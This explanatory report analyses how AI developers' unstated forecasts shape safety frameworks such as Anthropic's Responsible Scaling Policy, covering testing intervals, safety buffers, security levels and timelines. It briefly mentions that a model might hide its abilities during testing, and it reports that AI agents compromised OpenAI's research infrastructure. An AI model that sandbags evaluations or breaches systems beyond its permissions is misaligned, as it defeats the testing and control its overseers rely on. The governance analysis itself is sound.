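# How AI developers' unstated forecasts shape their safety commitments

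## Safety frameworks and the forecasts they take for granted

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its models for severely dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or automating AI research, and for acting on the results. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called on a developer to specify how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones.

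Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, were still missing from the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

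Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this requirement applies to roughly five to eight companies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks than before but finds that these have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. It rates Anthropic's as comparatively detailed. Anthropic also publishes its reasons for changing its rules, so many of the best-documented examples come from that company.

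### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes them as promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. The level of ability at which the promise takes effect is called the capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets a single threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The model then needs two sets of protections, which Anthropic together calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One guards against misuse by customers, and the other guards against criminals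 and other non-state attackers stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In its if-then commitment, Anthropic committed to showing through testing that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If the ASL-3 protections were not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model for sensitive topics. If those also failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

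Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after the tests had proved less decisive than it expected. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology: its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the threshold only for chemical and biological weapons, and commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections.

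As METR quotes it, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

### Forecasts, goals, plans and worst cases

Anyone who writes a rule of this kind has to suppose something about the future. A baseline forecast is what an organization expects to happen by default, and it sets its plans and rules against that expectation. (OpenAI's 2021 comparison is a baseline in another sense, a fixed point in the past for measuring how much help a model adds.)

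A goal is what the organization wants to happen. Anthropic, for example, now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public targets, which it says are not hard commitments. A plan is what the organization intends to do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections in force. A worst case is something it prepares for without expecting it, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy with the provision for deleting model weights. Next to that provision, Anthropic stated a baseline forecast, writing that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because stopgap measures would be enough.

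The wording does not always show whether a company is stating a goal or a forecast. Looking back on its 2023 policy, Anthropic says it "hoped" that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the dangers and governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company. Although "hoped" suggests a goal, a promise that a company can keep only if its hope comes true depends on that hope just as it would on a forecast.

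An implicit forecast is an unstated prediction that must hold for a rule to work as intended. Readers can find these forecasts by asking which predictions a rule depends on, and can then ask what the rule does if those predictions are false.

### One short rule: test every six months

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, two things automatically triggered a full round of tests. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The second was six months of improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Anthropic said it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric.

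The six-month rule depends on an implicit forecast that a model will not improve enough between tests to cross the threshold. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month of the trigger, so some seven months could pass between one result and the next. If a model tests at some margin *m* below the threshold and later improvements lift it by *r* each month, the rule works only if *m* is greater than 7*r*. Neither number appears in the policy.

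If the forecast is wrong and the model crosses the threshold in the fourth month, safeguards stay at the lower level until the next tests. Nothing flags the crossing sooner, because the rule depends only on the date.

The fourfold trigger doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast training will progress, because the tests come sooner if progress speeds up. But it relies on a forecast that danger will rise smoothly enough with effective compute that a fourfold increase won't exceed the safety margin.

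Two clauses elsewhere in the policy might still have caught the failure. The executive in charge of the policy could order a full assessment at any time, so protection against a mistaken forecast depended partly on that person's judgment. It also depended on a second forecast, because testers had to predict how far results might improve before the next round. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that these predictions would be informal estimates on open research questions.

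### A stated case: Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Some developers do write their assumptions down. The fullest example is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper describes AGI, for illustration, as a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan is separate from the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which puts the part of the plan about misuse into practice. The paper lists five assumptions and draws consequences from each.

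| Assumption | What the plan does as a result | What the plan can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation: frontier AI keeps coming from large-scale computation and data, learning and search | Fits its methods to today's way of building models | Safety methods for AI built in some other way |
| No human ceiling: progress does not stop at the level of the most capable people | Uses AI systems to help oversee AI systems | Oversight that relies on people alone |
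| Uncertain timelines: powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favours "anytime" measures that developers can apply at short notice | Foundational research that may take many years |
| Potential for accelerating improvement: AI that does research could speed up AI progress | Prepares to hand more safety research to AI | Safety work that moves only at the pace of human researchers |
| Approximate continuity: gradual increases in inputs bring no large jumps in general ability | Tests the approach step by step and extrapolates trends | Protection against arbitrarily capable AI, including superintelligence |

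These assumptions are not all of the same kind. Those about timelines and acceleration are only that something is plausible enough to prepare for, so they are closer to a worst case than to a baseline forecast. The argument for acceleration depends on a ratio, *r* = λ/β, where λ describes how research output scales with research effort and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This *r* is unrelated to the monthly gain above.) If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, software progress keeps speeding up whenever *r* exceeds 1. Shah and colleagues plan for acceleration even though the estimates they cite are inconclusive: 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and a median above 1 in other fields, though not by a statistically significant amount.

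Paradigm continuation and continuity are true forecasts, and they let the plan leave out the most. Assuming continuity allows the plan to put off superintelligence until there is better evidence about it. To support this assumption, Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. They also searched for single tasks on which a model's accuracy had jumped from chance to above 90%, and found only a few. Many apparent jumps disappear when researchers switch to a smoother measure of performance, but Shah and colleagues raise a good objection to this evidence. The researchers may have chosen the smoother measure only after seeing the jump, and the abrupt measure is often the one that matters in practice.

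The continuity assumption also concerns only jumps relative to computation, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues explicitly make no such claim about calendar time, since automated research could make those inputs grow suddenly. The assumption would therefore not support a six-month testing rule, which depends on progress being steady over calendar time.

Because Shah and colleagues state their assumptions, they can also tell readers what happens if one fails. If the current paradigm stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but the danger also decreases. If a different paradigm replaces it, they say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

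Even so, the list is incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralized development. If those capabilities came instead from combining several components, each easy to copy, a bad actor could rebuild one component without its protections, and safeguards on any single component would no longer block access. The plan also relies on the expectation that AI will speed up safety research and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near term. The paper defers the question of what to do if capabilities pull well ahead.

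### Four kinds of forecast

The five assumptions DeepMind lists are all about technology. Safety frameworks also depend on expectations about people and institutions, and four kinds of forecast matter most.

The first forecast is the pace of capability, which both the six-month rule and the continuity assumption involve. The second is the time needed for safeguards. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, requires its protections to be in place before a model reaches the matching threshold, according to the excerpts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That works smoothly only if the company can build protections faster than its models approach the threshold. Here, though, the rule covers the case where the forecast is wrong. G42 must restrict deployment if its misuse protections are late, and pause further capabilities development if its security is late.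 The safeguard can then still hold, provided the company notices the delay in time and is willing to restrict deployment or pause development.

The third forecast is about how rivals will behave. Shah and colleagues note that if only one developer protects its models, an attacker can use a less secure one from another developer. They treat this as a limitation of a technical plan, whereas some frameworks address it with a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do.

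The fourth forecast concerns what governments will do. METR wrote at the outset that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and that developers could take them as a first step. Such commitments are therefore enough only if someone follows them with further measures. Anthropic's hope for government help at the higher thresholds also depended on others acting.

### What a rule cannot reveal

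The text of a rule shows what must be true for the rule to work, but not what the developer believed. The developer may have doubted the forecast and adopted the rule because it was practical, or because there was nothing better.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. A reader who compared only the two versions could easily and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had come to expect slower progress. But whatever Anthropic thought about the pace of AI, the longer interval relies on a stronger assumption about future progress, because a model has twice as long to improve unobserved.

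Evidence of what a company believed has to come from elsewhere, such as its leaders' public predictions or the explanations it gave when it changed a rule. Explanations written afterwards need to be read with some care. Anthropic, for example, published its account of its 2023 hopes two and a half years later, when it already knew which ones had failed.

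## What AI developers have forecast, and how the forecasts turned out

The leaders of AI companies often predict how soon their technology will reach some milestone, but few of these forecasts can be scored, because few have both a date and a precise definition of the milestone. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made at least one forecast that has both.

### Dated forecasts from three developers

In its March 2025 response to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic was more definite: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The website forecast will be wrong if such systems haven't emerged by the end of spring 2027, while the forecast sent to the government gives only an earliest likely date and could hold even if they didn't arrive until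 2029.

Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses any digital tool that a human worker can, works through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and controls laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections. It is too early to score this forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward, though formal validation of that result could take several years. AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows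 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI said it was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Other reporters treated the dates as forecasts. The Information described them as a "very specific prediction" from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" them internally. Whether the dates were goals or forecasts affects the scoring, because a company can miss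 a goal without having been wrong about what it expected.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

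The measurements show heavy use: by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. But people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In data OpenAI published in November, its agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. None of this contradicts the claim, because an intern who works "under human direction" is allowed to need help. The forecast was correct, but OpenAI both set the test and judged the result.

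The 2028 forecast for an automated researcher is still unresolved, as is a newer forecast from Pachocki. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of its own successors as early as 2027, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times, 2026). Pachocki added that techniques for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up.

Google DeepMind has made a less definite forecast. In its 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues called powerful AI by 2030 plausible. Nobody can score that forecast before 2031, and even if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, it may still have been plausible.

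### How leaders compare with other forecasters

Company leaders have a poor record on their boldest short-term predictions. By August 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had graded five of the twelve prominent forecasts it tracks and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and xAI's Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth forecast, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true when a Google DeepMind model did so.

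Todd judges company leaders less harshly. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with Todd's own predictions and those of superforecasters (the people with the best track record at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts and company leaders. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though "only a little".

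Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public: on average well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
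| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation |

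The 32% and 23% were Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most but still far too low. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the newer trend and the older one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

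Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Among the results in the table, forecasters most underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

The Ledger's verdict and Todd's are compatible, because the Ledger marks a forecast as missed once its deadline passes, while Todd considers how late the predicted event was. Todd thinks anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a generous reading of "a little" too optimistic, since it lets an event take three times as long as the leader said. Anthropic's submission put powerful AI at least 21 months away. Stretching that wait in the same proportion would put its arrival between December 2026 and the middle of 2030. Todd offers the rule only for forecasts of about six months, so this is only an illustration,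 but a company that wanted safeguards ready in time would have to plan for the early end of such a range.

Another point of comparison is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, based on preliminary data. Progress has therefore been slower than the scenario but faster than most experts expected, and closer to the scenario than many experts would have thought likely.

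### METR's measurements of the pace

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds this point by fitting a curve for each model:

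*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of completing the task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, estimated that AI models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

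A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 10. Projecting the older seven-month trend forward from one hour in March 2025 gives about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

Changing the tasks can change the estimated doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks but kept its method. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, with a range of 129 to 211, and 131 days on the new ones.

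METR has attached several warnings to these numbers. In 2025 it wrote that capabilities were clearly increasing very rapidly "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. Models that did well on its tasks still could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. The series covers only public models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay some measurements or lead METR to skip a release.

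In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true horizon could already have been well past 24 hours, or barely longer than its predecessor's five hours.

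Outside researchers have also found problems with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale may explain some of the speed-up as models crossed that range, but it can't explain the most recent gains, which are far above 30 minutes.

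METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

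*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections built on METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections convert scores on a general capability index into time horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's warning that success on neatly defined tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Time horizons are better evidence that progress has sped up than of what a model can do in a real job.

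### Why a public forecast may differ from the one used in planning

Companies make public forecasts for an audience. Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI would arrive appeared in a document that asked the US government for tighter export controls on chips, more help with security at AI companies, and 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. An earlier date makes these requests more urgent, which is a reason to treat the date as part of an argument. The forecast may still be sincere, and Anthropic also gave officials a technical projection that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027.

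Money can have a similar effect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that OpenAI presented its research dates together with a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. A company that needs that much money has a reason to choose the more ambitious of the dates it finds plausible. Recruiting may add to this, since researchers who want to work on the most capable systems will be drawn to a company that expects to build them soon. These incentives don't show that OpenAI adjusted its dates.

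Secrecy can also leave a company's public forecast behind its private one. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's planners can therefore use evidence that outsiders cannot use to check a forecast. That same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. US law requires companies to disclose risks in such filings, so the audience also affects what a company chooses to mention.

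Even a candid company would need more than one forecast. Its finance staff may want a middle estimate, while its safety staff have to prepare for the earliest reasonably likely date. Anthropic's phrase "as soon as" describes an early date, and the company's middle estimate could have been years later.

An accurate public forecast is therefore weak evidence about a company's safety rules. Anthropic chose a six-month testing interval so that its tests could be thorough. Five months later, it told the government in a submission how soon powerful AI could arrive, and it kept the same interval throughout 2025. That schedule alone would have required only three rounds of tests between the submission and December 2026.

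The same gap appeared in practice at OpenAI in 2026. The company had correctly predicted how capable its agents would be by September, but its safeguards were not ready for them in July. By its own measurements, it had its research intern on schedule. Seven weeks before the announcement, however, it had temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defenses.

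## How the expected pace of progress sets testing schedules and safeguard deadlines

In a safety framework, a developer's forecast of how fast AI will improve determines how often the developer needs to test its models and how early it needs to start building safeguards for the next capability threshold. If models improve faster than expected, one may cross the threshold between two rounds of tests or before the safeguards exist.

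### How an interval and a buffer fit together

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a safety buffer of six times effective compute between the level that triggers the warning and the level it considered dangerous.

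The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests are set to give a warning at 100. A model with 99 units passes. By the next test it has grown fourfold, to 396 units, and triggers the warning. It could still grow by about half before reaching 600, so Anthropic can continue training while it finishes the tests. If the tests were run only after each eightfold increase, the same model would reach 792 units before anyone tested it again.

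After an alarm, Anthropic would pause training unless the stronger protections were ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

How long all this takes depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows *g*-fold in a year, a *k*-fold increase takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

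| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 2-fold | Time to grow 4-fold (the interval) | Time to grow 6-fold (the buffer) | Time left after a late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 35-fold | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

All three growth rates come from Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth as an example of ordinary progress, combining a threefold increase in computation with a threefold gain from better algorithms. Growth of 81-fold is the same progress at double speed. The middle rate is a rough estimate, from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), of the average pace from 2018 to 2024. That estimate includes a threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training run, and it falls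 to about 12-fold without that gain.

Faster progress would bring the fourfold tests closer together. The danger is that it would also shorten the time in the last column, which is how long Anthropic would have if a model barely passed one test and set off the alarm at the next. Anthropic later aimed to finish a round of testing within about a month. At 81-fold growth, testing would use up nearly all the remaining time, leaving almost none to build safeguards if training continued.

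Anthropic anticipated some of this in 2023, when it suggested that higher levels of risk might require tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

### Six months and no fixed buffer

In its next major revision, in October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, to give its teams time for more thorough tests, and dropped the sixfold buffer. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be, so it would rely instead on its testers' informal forecasts. If a model came out just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

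Anthropic had a fair point that nobody knew whether six was the right number for the buffer, and that a precise figure based on a poor estimate can be falsely reassuring. But a fixed buffer let anyone check whether the testing interval was short enough, and the six-month interval would have failed. At 35-fold growth a year, a model improves about 3.3-fold over three months plus a month of testing, which is well within a sixfold buffer. Over six months plus a month of testing, it improves about eightfold. The fourfold trigger would not have forced an earlier test, because without the later improvements a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months at that pace. Anthropic could test more often than its rule required, but the rule alone no longer guaranteed the margin Anthropic had once aimed for.

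METR's time horizons give a similar result. Over six months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold if they double every seven months and 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. Anthropic would have needed to test about every three months, the interval it had abandoned, to keep growth between tests at 1.8-fold after the trend sped up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind also dropped their numbers

OpenAI started with a stricter rule, promising in December 2023 to test its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. thezvi quoted this promise in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and warned that developers might treat such requirements as boxes to tick. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a looser target of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, OpenAI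 would have tested about every four months, while DeepMind's compute rule alone would have allowed almost ten months between tests.

By February 2025, DeepMind had dropped both numbers. It said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", according to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence. DeepMind also planned an alert threshold, a test result that would show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. To set that threshold, DeepMind has to predict how much the model will improve between rounds. It therefore still needs the forecast that was implicit in the sixfold interval, but outsiders can no longer work out what that forecast is.

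OpenAI's 2025 framework has no doubling rule either. It ties testing mainly to planned releases and large jumps in capability. OpenAI wrote in that revision that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that stronger models would need more planning.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever the pace of training. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it concludes that a model for internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion.

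Such triggers respond to faster progress, as the fourfold rule did, but they rely on the developer to notice and admit that a model is significantly more capable. Under the fourfold rule, an outsider who knew the growth rate could calculate when the next test was due. In March 2025, METR found that three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, still did not address how often to test.

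### Tests that take longer than a model stays current

Some of the most useful evidence takes longer to gather than any of these intervals allows. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with dangerous biology by running a wet-lab trial, in which some participants do real laboratory work with the model's help and others do it without. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite, it said that newer models arrive before its wet-lab trials finish.

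A late test result can still be useful if it is alarming. If an older model gave novices significant help, a more capable one without safeguards probably would too. A reassuring result goes out of date much sooner, because the new model may succeed where the old one failed. Fast progress therefore makes it especially hard to show that a current model is safe.

Anthropic had this difficulty after it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In February 2026, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, said the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, and that the results of a well-funded randomized trial were still to come. Over those nine months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown more than fivefold.

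### Why Anthropic left the later safety levels undefined

Anthropic's first policy described the protections for ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and everything above it almost blank, because Anthropic thought any definitions it wrote for such distant levels would almost certainly not last. It promised to define each level just before it was needed, writing the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before an ASL-4 model, and so on.

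This was a sensible way to avoid writing rules for systems nobody had built. But it depended on an implicit forecast that models would advance slowly enough for Anthropic to work out what each level required before they reached it. Anthropic did expect ASL-4 tests to be hard to design, partly because a model might hide its abilities and partly because many models working together might do things that one could not.

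Anthropic's forecast for ASL-3 was accurate. In 2023 it wrote that the requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated them 20 months later.

On March 31, 2025, less than two months before that activation, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance. The company said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

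The explanation is reasonable, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research, or the other way round. Anthropic also described some higher thresholds in the same revision, including substantial help to a state's weapons program, but it did not describe the protection a model would need at that point. In May 2025, Anthropic still expected to explain the ASL-4 standards in "a future update". It promised to describe the safeguards for every threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, but it could keep that promise at the last moment, which would be too late to start on security that takes years to build.

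In its 2026 policy, Anthropic stopped specifying future protections because it had found lists of required controls too rigid. The policy instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This avoids committing to the wrong controls, but it gives engineers a less specific target and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the work is late.

### Two years to build the strongest security

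In 2025 Anthropic stated a forecast about building safeguards in time, writing that those it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

By February 2026 that looked doubtful for the higher thresholds, which covered major help to state weapons programs and dramatically faster AI research. People generally understood these thresholds to require protection against theft by states. Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

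In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, published a report on protecting model weights that describes five levels of security. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's statement applies only to its top security level. Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for dramatically faster AI research and warned that a higher standard might be necessary. Anthropic's current recommendations to the industry call for security roughly in line with SL4, one level below the level RAND thought impossible. RAND's statement therefore supports Karnofsky's view only if the strongest states make stealing the weights a top priority. For lesser threats, the main evidence is Karnofsky's own judgment. He was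 well informed, but he had been arguing for the policy to change.

If Karnofsky was right, the old commitment had become a commitment to pause, because a model would reach the threshold before the safeguards were ready. In 2023 Anthropic had prepared for this by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic later removed this promise, which none of the other four frameworks they reviewed contained. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised only to set expectations with "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. That costs far less than keeping enough money in reserve, and it would do little to help a company that could not afford to pause.

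### Safety plans with dates

A company can also set a date for its safety work and try to finish before the dangerous capability arrives. In 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. It created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an automated alignment researcher of nearly human ability and then run it at very large scale. OpenAI planned to give this effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023.

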